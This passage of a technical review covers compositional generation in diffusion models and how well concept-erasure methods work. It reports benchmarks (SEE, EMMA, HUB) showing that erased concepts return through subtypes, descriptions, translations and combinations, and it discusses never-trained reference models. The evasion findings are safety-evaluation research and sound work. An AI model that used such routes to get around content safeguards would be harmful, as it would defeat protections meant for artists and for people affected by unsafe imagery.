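Here $k$ is the number of concepts, and $x_{\text{rest}}$ is the part of the image that no concept controls. Bradley and colleagues proved that ordinary diffusion sampling produces this distribution when their conditions hold exactly. In real scenes the conditions hold only roughly, because objects cast shadows and hide one another. They still hold roughly in cluttered scenes, which helps explain why the original rule worked for Liu, Li and colleagues, whose training images contained up to five objects.

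A style such as "oil painting" changes every pixel, so it has no region of its own. The theory can still apply if the image can be redescribed by variables that separate style from subject, even if nobody knows what those variables are. But the usual step-by-step sampling is then not guaranteed to find the right images. In one test, yellow objects combined well with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with brown, gray, green or red ones, although in principle every pair should have worked.

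### Learning from half of the combinations

People usually type a single prompt, such as "a dog in a red hat", and the network has to combine the parts by itself. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied how a diffusion model learns to do this. Each of their pictures showed one object that was a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. They trained the model on four of these and withheld the other four. They gave the model the attributes as three numbers instead of text, so that a poor text encoder could not cause a failure.

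The training set contained the large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one attribute. The distance of a withheld combination is the number of attributes in which it differs from the nearest training combination.

| Distance | Combinations | When the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (in training) | Large red circle, large red triangle, small red circle, large blue circle | First |
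| 1 | Large blue triangle, small blue circle, small red triangle | Next, with blue at about epoch 20 |
| 2 | Small blue triangle | Last, at about epoch 40 |

By the fourth epoch (one pass through the training data), the model had learned rough shapes and sizes, but it kept drawing withheld objects in red, the majority colour, for much longer. Then, quite suddenly, it began to draw small blue triangles, which it had never seen.

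Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplication. A picture of a small blue triangle must get size, colour and shape right. If the model gets each attribute right half the time, and its mistakes are independent, all three are right in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of pictures. When each attribute reaches 90%, the joint figure is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%. Accuracy on each attribute has risen less than twofold, while accuracy on the combination has risen almost sixfold. One weak attribute can also keep the joint figure low, as colour did in the experiment. If shape and size are always right but colour is right only 10% of the time, the average over the attributes is 70%, yet only 10% of pictures are correct.

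Some of the suddenness comes from how accuracy was measured. A separate classifier judged each of the three attributes, and the accuracy measure multiplied their results. An average of the same results rose smoothly. The product is still the right measure for anyone who wants the whole object, since an image with any wrong attribute, such as a small red triangle, is the wrong picture.

They add a toy model of learning. If a model has a chance $p$ of acquiring each of $n$ abilities at every step, and never loses one, then the chance that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

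$$P(n) = \big(1 - (1-p)^t\big)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1$, a model needs 22 steps to have a 90% chance of learning one ability, 32 steps for all three and 44 for all ten. Learning ten abilities therefore takes only about twice as long as learning one, although ten two-valued attributes can be combined in 1,024 ways. In this simplified picture, a model that has nearly learned the individual abilities can soon produce a very large number of combinations.

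The number and choice of training examples also mattered. The model could change an object's colour after about ten pictures of a large blue circle, but it needed considerably more pictures of large red triangles before it could change shape. It learned to combine attributes only if the training data let it separate them. In one training set, the only small objects were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on some of the missing combinations did not fix this and sometimes overwrote what the model had already learned.

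Okawa and colleagues repeated the main test on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes. The model again learned combinations later if they were further from the training data. The one exception was a withheld combination that the model learned before it had finished learning the training ones, which the researchers attribute to the imbalance between men and women in the photographs.

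### Abilities that prompts do not reach

In these experiments, a combination counted as learned when the model drew it on request. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that the ability can be there earlier. They trained models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, withheld small blue circles, and saved copies of the models as training went on. Then they asked each copy for a small blue circle in three ways:

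- They gave the normal description.
- They changed the model's internal activations directly, adding or subtracting the component that corresponds to a concept such as blue.
- They exaggerated the colour in the description, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

With the normal description, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. The second and third methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps onward.

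Neither the exaggerated request nor changing the activations helped before about 6,000 steps. Something in the model had therefore changed by then, and the exaggerated request wasn't simply supplying what the model lacked. Park and colleagues also took the part of a finished model that reads the description and put it into earlier copies. Normal descriptions then began to work at about the same point as the other two methods. This suggests that the rest of the network could already draw the combination at that point, but the model hadn't yet learned to connect the request to it.

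Park and colleagues trained a model on CelebA but withheld one combination, women in hats. After two million training steps, the model still did not draw women in hats when given the normal description. When they changed its activations, it drew them from about 500,000 steps on. The study is small and uses mostly synthetic pictures, as they acknowledge. Still, it is a clear case where a failed prompt does not show that a model is unable to make the picture, and erasure tests often rely on failed prompts.

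Incomplete captions made the gap worse. People seldom write "red strawberry", so a model may learn red as part of what a strawberry is. When Park and colleagues asked a leading generator for a yellow strawberry, it drew a red one. They reproduced this by deleting the word "red" from a growing share of the captions for red triangles, then asking for a blue triangle, which was not in the training data. As the share rose toward 100%, the triangle the model drew changed from blue to purple to red. With half of the captions incomplete, three of five runs still failed on the normal description after 2,000 steps, while the exaggerated one worked after about 1,000.

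### What goes on inside one network

This leaves open why one network learns to combine and another doesn't. Bradley investigated this with a task that has a clear answer. Each model trained on CLEVR images of one to three objects, then had to place more than three in one image. The models differed in how they received the objects' positions. The table shows the largest number of objects each model could place. This measure is generous, because a model only had to succeed some of the time at every number up to that one.

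| Position information | Ordinary network | Network made local |
|---|---|---|
| A grid that marks every object | 7 | Not tested |
| A list of every object's position | 3 | 9 |
| The position of one random object | 2 | 9 |

The successful grid model had learned to work locally. When it denoised one part of the image, its prediction depended mainly on nearby pixels and on the instruction for that place. In the two failing models, distant instructions interfered. Bradley then redesigned both failing networks so that they had to work locally, and each reached nine objects. Locality is therefore a likely cause of the success, at least in these simple scenes. This also agrees with the earlier theory, in which Bradley proved that a distribution splits into independent parts, one for each condition, exactly when its scores are local in this way.

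Large text-to-image models separate concepts less cleanly. Bradley asked SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, for a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right. Each word had almost the same influence on every part of the image, and SDXL rarely put all three animals in the right places. Its internal activations partly separated different kinds of concept. Across 24 prompts, concepts of the same kind, such as two animals, had an average similarity of 0.41 to 0.47, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 for concepts of different kinds, such as an animal and an art style. This would fit the common experience that "a watercolor of a cat" works better than "a cat and a dog". But the evidence is thin, because the separation inside the network was 1.4 to 1.6 on Bradley's measure, compared with 1.42 for the finished pixels. Bradley calls the SDXL experiments only suggestive.

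### Where combining still breaks down

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, think that studies like Okawa's and Park's make combining properties look easier than it is. When a single object's colour and size vary continuously, the training data covers the possible combinations densely, but it does not when scenes contain several objects. They therefore built scenes from pairs of properties with ten values each, such as the colour of a sphere and the colour of a cube. They withheld between 0 and 80 of the 100 possible combinations of values from the training data, which still included every individual value.

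Accuracy on withheld pairs fell as more pairs were withheld. Larger training sets improved accuracy but didn't stop the decline. Accuracy held up best for matching colours to objects, less well for counting, and worst for spatial relations. With half of the pairs withheld, the kinds of errors also differed between tasks. The model confused purple with red or blue, and it drew one object too many or too few, so it had partly learned colours and numbers. Its errors in position showed no clear pattern. In a more realistic test with ten kinds of everyday object, the model often drew only one of the two objects when it had never seen that pair together.

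Counting was difficult even when no combinations were withheld. With 2,000 training images, the models memorized the data and counted almost perfectly. With 10,000 or 50,000, they had too many images to memorize and not enough to learn the general skill, so accuracy collapsed. It recovered at 100,000. Placing the objects on a fixed grid made counting much easier. Jeong and colleagues conclude that these are fundamental limits of current diffusion models, but their experiments, mostly on networks of about 90 million parameters, are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

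Evidence from larger models is nevertheless consistent with this. Jeong and colleagues note that text-to-image models get more than 80% of single-object tasks right on GenEval, a standard benchmark, but often less than half of those with several objects. In *SANEval*, Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) collected about 5,250 prompts with images from six leading models and report that trouble remains with multiple objects, attributes, counts and spatial relations. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) lists counting and precise positioning as the weakest skills of even the best models.

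OpenAI's announcement of DALL·E described the problem of *attribute binding*, or attaching each property to the right object. Its example is a hedgehog with a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green pants. There are 24 ways to assign the four colours to the four garments, and only one is correct, so a model can draw all the garments and colours and still get the picture wrong. OpenAI reported that success fell sharply as it added objects, and that rewording a caption could ruin the result. When Liu, Li and colleagues asked for a bear in a red forest, they got a red bear. Some later tools avoid such errors by giving the model a sketch or a set of boxes to fill, but a person or another program has to supply that layout, as *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) points out.

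Whether a model can produce a new combination also depends on the combination's rarest part. Okawa and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for animals in unusual colours. It recoloured lizards and goldfish, but for pandas it changed the background or the lighting instead of the animal, probably because its training data contained no pandas in other colours. Adding prompts does not supply a part that is missing altogether. GLIDE, one of the models that Liu, Li and colleagues used, was trained in a way designed to avoid pictures of people, and combinations that included "person" failed. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports signs that trained diffusion models already encode combinations absent from their training data, but it too tests only new arrangements of known parts.

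## Does erasing a concept also erase its subtypes, descriptions and combinations?

Someone who erases "dog" from a model presumably also wants it to stop producing poodles, dogs that the prompt describes without using the word, and dogs next to bicycles. The usual test uses stock prompts that cover none of these cases. *Receler* (2023), which introduced an erasure method, was an early paper to test prompts that leave out the target's name. In its sample pictures, models edited with ESD or UCE still respond to these prompts with images close to the unedited model's. These samples don't give a failure rate, but several groups have since built larger tests that do.

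### From vehicles to cars

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark called SEE around a hierarchy of 79 everyday objects in 11 broad classes, such as vehicles, animals and food. Each prompt names an object alone ("car") or with one, two or all three of size, colour and material. Each attribute has three options, which gives 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four pictures per prompt. CLIP and three models that answer questions about images then checked what the pictures showed.

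The hierarchy determines what each erasure should cover. Erasing "vehicle" should remove cars and red cars, while erasing "car" should remove red cars but not buses. SEE measures how an edit affects concepts near the target, whether the target comes back through its subtypes (evasion), and whether the target's attributes move to other objects (leakage).

The edited models did poorly on evasion. In seven of the eleven classes, all six still drew members of the erased class in more than 80% of pictures. (Saha and colleagues count eight classes, but three methods fall below 80% for accessories and three for electronics.) After UCE erased "animal", the model drew animals in 94.8% of pictures, up slightly from 92.6% before.

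Some of SEE's classes are not true categories. A fork is not a kind of kitchen, so there is little reason to expect an edit to the word "kitchen" to erase forks. But "vehicle", "animal", "food" and "furniture" are ordinary categories, and the edits did almost nothing to erase their subtypes, probably because an edit for "vehicle" is given only that word and not "car".

Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, illustrate the same failure with the target "mammal". When an earlier method called Semantic Surgery is used to erase "mammal", the model still generates a poodle if the prompt asks for one running in a park. In their examples, ESD also fails to erase particular mammals.

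Semantic Surgery leaves the model's weights alone and edits the encoded prompt. It looks for terms in the prompt that resemble the target, then subtracts them:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_k \omega_k\,[E(t_k) - E(\varnothing)].$$

Here $h$ is the encoded prompt, $E$ is the text encoder, $t_k$ are the terms the method picks out, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, $\omega_k$ is the weight of each term and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The method depends on picking the right terms. If the CLIP similarity between "poodle" and "mammal" is too low, it subtracts nothing.

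As a remedy, Dai and colleagues' version, HGSS, looks words up in WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. WordNet lists a poodle as a kind of mammal, so HGSS adds "poodle" to the terms it subtracts when erasing mammals. To limit mistakes, HGSS ignores very general categories such as "object", which would otherwise link a car to an apple, and checks compound nouns as a whole, so that erasing mammals does not remove a baseball bat. For words that WordNet lacks, such as brand names, it uses similarity instead.

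The table shows how often CLIP recognised the erased class when the prompt named one of its members. Lower is better.

| Method | Vehicle | Animal | Food | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 95.7 | 92.6 | 94.3 | 97.0 |
| ESD | 94.0 | 94.2 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| UCE | 94.2 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 97.0 |
| MACE | 91.6 | 89.7 | 88.0 | 93.6 |
| Semantic Surgery | 21.1 | 33.8 | 25.3 | 30.0 |
| HGSS | 6.3 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

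Across all eleven classes, HGSS lowered the average to 10.02%, from 29.54% with Semantic Surgery. Looking words up in a hierarchy evidently helps, but it also means that WordNet defines the concept. HGSS does not change the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model without it can generate the mammals again.

### Red birds and yellow trees

Erasing an object suppresses its variants better than erasing a class suppresses its members, presumably because "small red car" still contains the word "car". In Saha and colleagues' study, CLIP detected the erased object in 23% to 34% of the edited models' pictures, compared with 93% of the unedited model's. Failures became more common as the prompt differed more from the bare name. When "bird" was erased, every method prevented the model from drawing "a bird", but none prevented it from drawing a red bird.

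One response is to erase a concept's variants along with it. Saha and colleagues tried erasing "couch" and all 63 of its variants in a single edit, but the edited models still drew couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked much better, though models edited with RECE and MACE still drew things that resembled couches. This approach also covers only the sizes, colours and materials on the list of variants.

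When a prompt names two objects, erasing one can move its attribute to the other. Saha and colleagues measured this leakage by asking for an erased object with an attribute and a second object without one, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. The unedited model already gave the attribute to the second object in 35% of pictures, which is the binding problem that OpenAI reported for DALL·E. After erasure, the figure rose to between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM). Saha and colleagues also examined cross-attention maps, which show the parts of the picture that each word influences. When bench was the erased object in a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, the influence of "wooden" moved to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

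In an unedited model's attention maps, a word's influence is concentrated when its object appears in the picture and diffuse when it doesn't. Saha and colleagues found the reverse in the edited models, where influence was concentrated when the erasure worked and diffuse when the object came back. They report a strong correlation across the methods but don't explain it.

Dai and colleagues' second example is a prompt for a yellow car and a green tree, with "car" erased. ESD left the car in the picture. Semantic Surgery removed the car but turned the tree yellow. Subtracting a direction from the whole encoded prompt cannot control which noun an adjective modifies.

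HGSS therefore has a second part, which adjusts the encoded prompt three times during the first 60% of the denoising steps, while the layout is still forming. Each adjustment makes the attention maps of "green" and "tree" more like each other and less like those of the other words. HGSS also encodes the prompt with "car" blanked out and uses that version to guide what the rest should look like.

Dai and colleagues report that Semantic Surgery leaked the attribute in 82.22% of pictures and HGSS in 38.30%, which is close to the unedited model's 35.01%. Their comparison on SEE shows that the two parts do different jobs. In the table, "neighbours kept" is the share of pictures that correctly show something the edit should have left alone.

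| Version | Evasion | Leakage | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Surgery | 29.54 | 82.22 | 31.22 |
| With the word lookup only | 12.19 | 42.44 | 21.39 |
| With the attribute adjustment only | 29.40 | 72.01 | 31.31 |
| HGSS (both) | 10.02 | 38.30 | 30.04 |

In the last column, HGSS draws only 30% of the neighbouring concepts it should keep, so some of its success at evasion may come from drawing less of everything. Dai and colleagues warn that they chose these neighbours differently from Saha and colleagues, so the 30% is not comparable with the other methods' 53% to 67%. But they give no figure for the unedited model on their own selection, which readers need to interpret the 30%. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of painting styles and common objects, HGSS kept 94.63% of the other objects after erasing one, so it does not always cause broad damage. The evidence that HGSS can find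 a poodle is still stronger than the evidence that it can separate the poodle from its surroundings in a complicated prompt.

### Descriptions without the name

WordNet does not help when the prompt contains no word for the target. *EMMA* tests this on 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and 7 kinds of inappropriate content. For most targets, it includes prompts that name the target, prompts that use a variant such as "kitten" for "cat", and short and long descriptions that avoid the name. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, and people checked that they matched the concept. One description for "dog" mentions a loyal, energetic companion with a wagging tail.

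The published scores give the share of pictures without the target. MACE, for instance, falls from 98.6 on object names to 70.5 on long descriptions. That looks like a clear measure of how much comes back, but the unedited model does not always draw a dog from a description either. The comparison is easier if you turn the scores around and look at the percentage of pictures in which the classifier did find the object:

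| Method | Name | Variant | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 94.3 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 83.5 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 78.8 |

With long descriptions, models edited with MACE still produced about two fifths as many objects as the unedited model, and those edited with ESD about half. The erasure was clearly incomplete, but it extended well beyond the name, since an edit that had only disconnected the word "dog" would have left the last column at about 77%. The method of Kumari and colleagues hardly erased objects in the first place, so its figure in the last column can't show whether erasure extends to descriptions.

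The test fails for celebrities. The unedited model produced a recognisable celebrity from only 4.0% of short descriptions and 7.5% of long ones, so a score of 98 after erasure does not show that the erasure worked. *EMMA* acknowledges this. The problem is less obvious for logos. MACE scores almost the same with the brand's name (89.8) as with a long description (89.5), but the edit cut the logo's appearances from 42.7% to 10.2% when the prompt used the name, and only from 15.8% to 10.5% when the prompt described it.

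In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB), Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) wanted to use prompts that were more realistic than long descriptions but still had the detail people often include. They had a language model list attributes of each target and write about 10,000 varied prompts from them. HUB covers ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of unsafe content. They left out objects because they thought hardly anyone would want to erase something as general as a car. They applied seven unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the percentage of pictures that still showed the target, for the unedited model and four of the seven methods.

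| Method | Celebrities | Styles | Characters | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 62.8 | 63.8 | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 36.3 | 3.4 | 60.3 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 34.3 |
| MACE | 0.2 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 34.4 |
| Receler | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 27.2 |

UCE's results vary the most between kinds of target. It removed celebrities almost perfectly and left unsafe content nearly untouched. Unsafe content can take many forms with no keyword in common, unlike a celebrity, who has a name and a face. Moon and colleagues suspect that this variety is why the edits fail. Small differences in the table mean little, especially for styles and characters, where the vision-language model used for detection was right only about 83% of the time in trials on labelled pictures.

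Moon and colleagues also translated 1,000 prompts per target into five European languages. The unedited model usually drew the target less often from the translations, so lower rates after erasure are hard to interpret. However, it drew celebrities slightly more often. After erasure with Kumari and colleagues' method, celebrities still appeared 2.2% of the time with English prompts and 12.8% with translated ones. A celebrity's name is usually the same in Spanish as in English, so the words around the name seem to have caused the increase.

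HUB checks for one target at a time. *Mosaic* (2026) reuses HUB's ten characters, adds objects, and provides 28,000 prompts that each describe an image containing several erased concepts.

### What goes missing nearby

An edit that affects more than a concept's name may also affect things that nobody asked to erase. This happened in all three benchmarks, though to different degrees. In SEE, the six edited models drew the things they should have kept in only 53% to 67% of pictures, while the unedited model scored about 92%. The edited models did worst on concepts close to the target, and none of them could draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased.

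*EMMA* reports much less damage to other objects. With one object erased, MACE drew randomly chosen other objects 91.6% of the time and similar ones 79.4% of the time, compared with about 94% for the unedited model in both cases. SEE's figure for MACE is 55.5%, even though both benchmarks use the same version of Stable Diffusion and the same 79 objects. The gap may be due to the prompts, since nearly all of SEE's add a size, colour or material and *EMMA*'s plain prompts do not.

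HUB tests for damage to concepts close to the erased one. For each target, Moon and colleagues took the 100 dictionary entries that CLIP places nearest to it and generated ten pictures of each. The entries near Pikachu, the yellow cartoon creature, include other characters but also ordinary yellow things. The unedited model drew a banana in eight pictures out of ten. Erasing Pikachu reduced that to four with MACE, two with ESD and one with Receler, and in a sample picture from MACE the banana was the wrong colour. Ten pictures is a small sample, but lemons showed a similar pattern, and the edits seem to have partly erased the colour yellow along with Pikachu.

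Erasing subtypes can also damage the broader concept they belong to. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) shows that Stable Diffusion gets visibly worse at drawing people in general as more celebrities are erased.

In HUB, Receler was the best method at removing targets but the worst at drawing the rest of a prompt that mentioned the target. UCE had the best average rank across HUB's nine measures but came sixth of seven at removing the target. The individual measures are therefore a better starting point for choosing a method than the average rank.

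### The man in the red cape

A model may also be able to rebuild an erased concept from familiar parts. In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has unlearned "Superman" but may still produce Superman-like images by combining a man, blue tights and a red cape. This is plausible given how these models combine what they know, but Nie and colleagues mention it in only one sentence of their discussion of related work and don't test it with an experiment.

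The argument holds only if three things are true. First, the erased model must still be able to draw the parts. This is likely, because an edit that stopped it drawing men or capes would be considered a bad one. Second, the model must put the blue on the tights and the red on the cape, and image generators often get such assignments wrong. Third, the result must count as Superman. A man in blue tights and a red cape could be a circus performer. If he also had the "S" on his chest, most people would say he was Superman, but then the prompt would probably have included something more specific than ordinary clothes.

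The closest to a measurement is Pham and colleagues' test with a description of Mario, which brought back considerably more of him than his name did. *Continuous Concepts Removal in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) includes pictures generated from similar descriptions of Mario and Spider-Man as examples of its method working, but there are too few to show how often it works.

Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, found that erased concepts could be recovered through combination with other concepts. If a model produces Superman this way after the concept was erased, we can't tell from the image alone whether the model retained information specific to Superman or used general information about men and capes.

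## Would a model that was never shown the concept pass the test?

A *never-trained reference* is a model trained from the start without the data that show the target concept. Suppose an image generator trained without any pictures of Superman were asked for a man in blue tights and a red cape. If people recognised the result as Superman, a model that had unlearned him could presumably produce him too without having kept anything specific to him. Researchers in machine unlearning often call the never-trained reference the "gold standard". In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) doubt that matching such a model gives people what they usually want from unlearning.

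### The formal standard

The never-trained reference is $A(D \setminus D_c)$ in the notation of the training-data definition. It is a model trained with the same starting weights and settings as the original, on everything except the examples $D_c$ that show the target.

Training involves chance, for instance in the order in which the network sees its examples, so two runs on the same data give different models. The reference is therefore a spread of possible models, and the formal standard compares probabilities. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, set out the usual version, which researchers borrowed from work on privacy, before arguing against it. Write $U$ for the weights that an unlearning method produces and $R$ for the weights that come from training without $D_c$. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-indistinguishable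 from retraining if, for every set $T$ of possible weights,

$$P(U \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(R \in T) + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad P(R \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(U \in T) + \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small tolerances (this $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the noise predictions in earlier formulas). If both are zero, the two spreads of models are identical.

The same bounds hold for pictures, because a picture depends only on the weights, the prompt and fresh random noise. Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and that never-trained models draw a recognisable Spider-Man in 20% of their pictures for some prompt. The unlearned model may then draw him in at most $e^{0.1} \times 20\% + 1\%$, or about 23%, of its pictures. By the second inequality, it must also draw him in at least 17%, so a model that never drew him would fail.

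Alkhatib and colleagues object that two models can have similar weights but behave differently. They flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers, which changed the weights by at most 2% overall, and accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points. This is a good reason to distrust an unlearning method if the only evidence for it is that its weights end up close to the reference model's. The objection doesn't apply to the definition above, because that definition compares probabilities instead of distances, and closeness in probability does carry over to behaviour.

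In practice, hardly anyone can afford to train a reference model without the concept. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, point out that earlier erasure papers treated the original model's pictures as the ground truth, although the original draws some things badly, such as the Tokyo Tower. They think a model retrained without the concept should be the reference instead, but they could not afford to train one. They also could not have left the concept out of CLIP, which reads the prompts, because its training data are not public. So they mostly compared pictures by eye.

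Some models can be given the same guarantee with less computation. The best-known method, as Alkhatib and colleagues describe it, splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To remove an image, the developer retrains only the model trained on the part that contained it. The developer has to plan for this before training, so the method cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

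### Removing data and suppressing pictures

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims that papers on unlearning often conflate. *Removal* eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. *Suppression* makes chosen outputs less likely, whatever the parameters still encode. ESD, UCE and HGSS are all suppression, since they start from a trained model and change how it responds. Bogen and colleagues suggest that such methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning.

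They list five mismatches between what people hope unlearning will do and what the methods can do. The first three matter most for testing.

Suppressing a concept does not remove it from a model. An edited model may never draw Spider-Man while pictures of him still shape its weights. Whether this matters depends on the complaint. A person who asks a company to delete her data under European privacy law may care only that the company stops using the data, not what the model produces. But in a 2019 case about Google's search results, the European Union's highest court accepted suppression. It required Google to hide certain results from users in the relevant countries, but not necessarily to delete the stored information.

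Removing information from the training data does not guarantee that it is suppressed in the model's outputs. A developer could delete every record that contains a certain phone number and retrain. The new model would still learn the format of phone numbers from other data, so it might produce that one, though removal perhaps makes this less likely.

**A model's outputs depend on what the user types as well as on the model itself.** Suppose a developer retrains a model without one woman's records but keeps those of similar people. A user who types in her address and other personal details may still get a correct guess about her health.

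All three depend on a distinction between kinds of information. *Observed information* appears explicitly in the training data. *Latent information* can be derived from it. If the training text states that Susan lives in Philadelphia and that Carlos is going to her house on Thursday, the model may infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia that day, although no sentence says so. Bogen and colleagues call more complex combinations *higher-order concepts*, such as Spider-Man, Cubism and artistic style. They admit that the line between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary. But a developer can delete only observed information from a training set, and most targets in the erasure literature are higher-order concepts.

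To suppress Spider-Man, a filter has to recognise him, so a company could remove him from the generator and still need a filter around it that can identify him.

### Which pictures are Spider-Man?

Building a never-trained reference requires deciding what goes into $D_c$. Bogen and colleagues work through this for Spider-Man. Removing only the copyrighted images of him that a search of the training set turns up would be too narrow, because photographs of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes would stay, and a model can learn the character from a costume.

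Or the developer might remove everything related to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. This would probably work, but the model could then no longer draw a fire engine or a person. Every boundary between these two extremes involves a trade-off that Bogen and colleagues describe as difficult, if not arbitrary.

Researchers have to define the concept before they can train the reference model, and a different definition gives a different pass mark. Suppose a reference trained without the copyrighted images draws Spider-Man in 20% of pictures, and one trained without the costumes as well draws him in 1%. An erased model that draws him in 15% would pass against the first reference but fail against the second. A claim that an edited model behaves "as if it had never seen" something is therefore incomplete unless the researchers describe what they left out of the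 reference's training data.

The same problem arises in copyright disputes. Bogen and colleagues argue that a company accused of copying an artist can't rule out her work as the cause by retraining its model without it and showing that the new model still produces similar pictures. Other copies of her work, or works derived from it, may remain in the data. They find the opposite argument, that her work was the cause because the outputs change a lot without it, more convincing but also flawed, since two models can differ a lot even when trained on exactly the same data.

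### Mickey Mouse without Disney's pictures

CommonCanvas, a family of models trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, is the best-known attempt at something like an image generator that was never shown the concept. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which includes a chapter on the project, reports roughly 70 million such images, less than 3% as many as in LAION, the web collection it uses for comparison. Human raters judged the largest CommonCanvas model comparable to Stable Diffusion 2.

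Bogen and colleagues gave CommonCanvas the prompt "Mickey Mouse", and it drew a recognisable Mickey Mouse. They think a court could find the picture substantially similar to Disney's character, although the training set contained no unlicensed copies of copyrighted Mickey Mouse images.

However, the training set did contain pictures of Mickey Mouse. People had photographed him, at Disney World for example, and released the photos under open licences. Bogen and colleagues print one beside the generated picture. CommonCanvas is therefore a never-trained reference for "unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse" but not for "Mickey Mouse". It confirms that removing images by licence doesn't always remove the character, but it can't show that a model could draw him without having seen him. A single picture also can't show how often he appears.

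Alkhatib and colleagues repeated the exercise with a larger CommonCanvas model and got recognisable pictures of SpongeBob, Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. They present these characters as absent from the training data, but they show training images of all five next to the generated pictures and concede that the model probably generalised from openly licensed images with some of the characters' features. They also chose the settings separately for each picture, with guidance scales from 10 to 20 (Fuchi and Takagi used 7.5), and report no failure rates. Their pictures extend the CommonCanvas evidence to more characters, but they don't make it clearer whether a model can generate a character it was never shown.

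Another example is a language model that still produced the word "Quaffle" after Microsoft researchers had made it unlearn Harry Potter. That model had learned about Harry Potter before the edit, so it doesn't show what a model never trained on Harry Potter would do.

### Cleaner experiments

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, were more careful about what was left in the data. They wanted to train a model on photographs but no art, so they started with a collection of photographs and removed those whose captions mentioned art, then those that CLIP placed close to art-related terms. This left 9.1 million photographs. They checked 10,000 of these by hand and found that about 0.7% still contained some art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, and none contained a painting. They estimate that about a third of the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain art.

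They also dealt with the problem that stopped Fuchi and Takagi by replacing CLIP with BERT, a text encoder trained only on text. BERT's training data may have included text about Van Gogh, but it had no images paired with that text.

For each of 17 artists, Ren and colleagues then trained a small add-on to the model on 9 to 50 of the artist's paintings. Participants saw three works by an artist and picked which of two generated images matched the style better. They preferred the new model's images to those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted with the artist's name, 76.2% of the time. The new model won only 31.5% of comparisons against a stronger way of using Stable Diffusion. When Ren and colleagues traced which training images had most influenced some results, the top five for a Matisse-like picture and for a Lichtenstein-like picture all came from the photographic collection.

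The model had to be taught these styles, so this isn't evidence that a model can imitate Matisse with no exposure. But a model never trained on art needed little teaching to imitate a particular painter. Even if a painter's work were completely removed from a model like this, the style could return after training on a few dozen paintings, so removal gives little protection to a painter who wants to stop imitations.

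Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an older and much larger experiment with filtered data. In Gandikota and colleagues' counts, filtering out explicit images before training cut the number of generated pictures with exposed body parts by only about half. The counts are consistent with at least two explanations. The filter may have missed some explicit images, as NudeNet did in Liu and colleagues' trial, or the model may have put bodies together from swimwear, medical pictures and other images the filter allowed.

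Toy models are the only reference models whose training data is known for certain. Okawa and colleagues made every training picture themselves, so they knew their model had never seen a small blue triangle, but it learned to draw them anyway. If someone had wanted to erase "small blue triangle" from a similar model, Okawa's model, used as the reference, would have failed the usual test badly.

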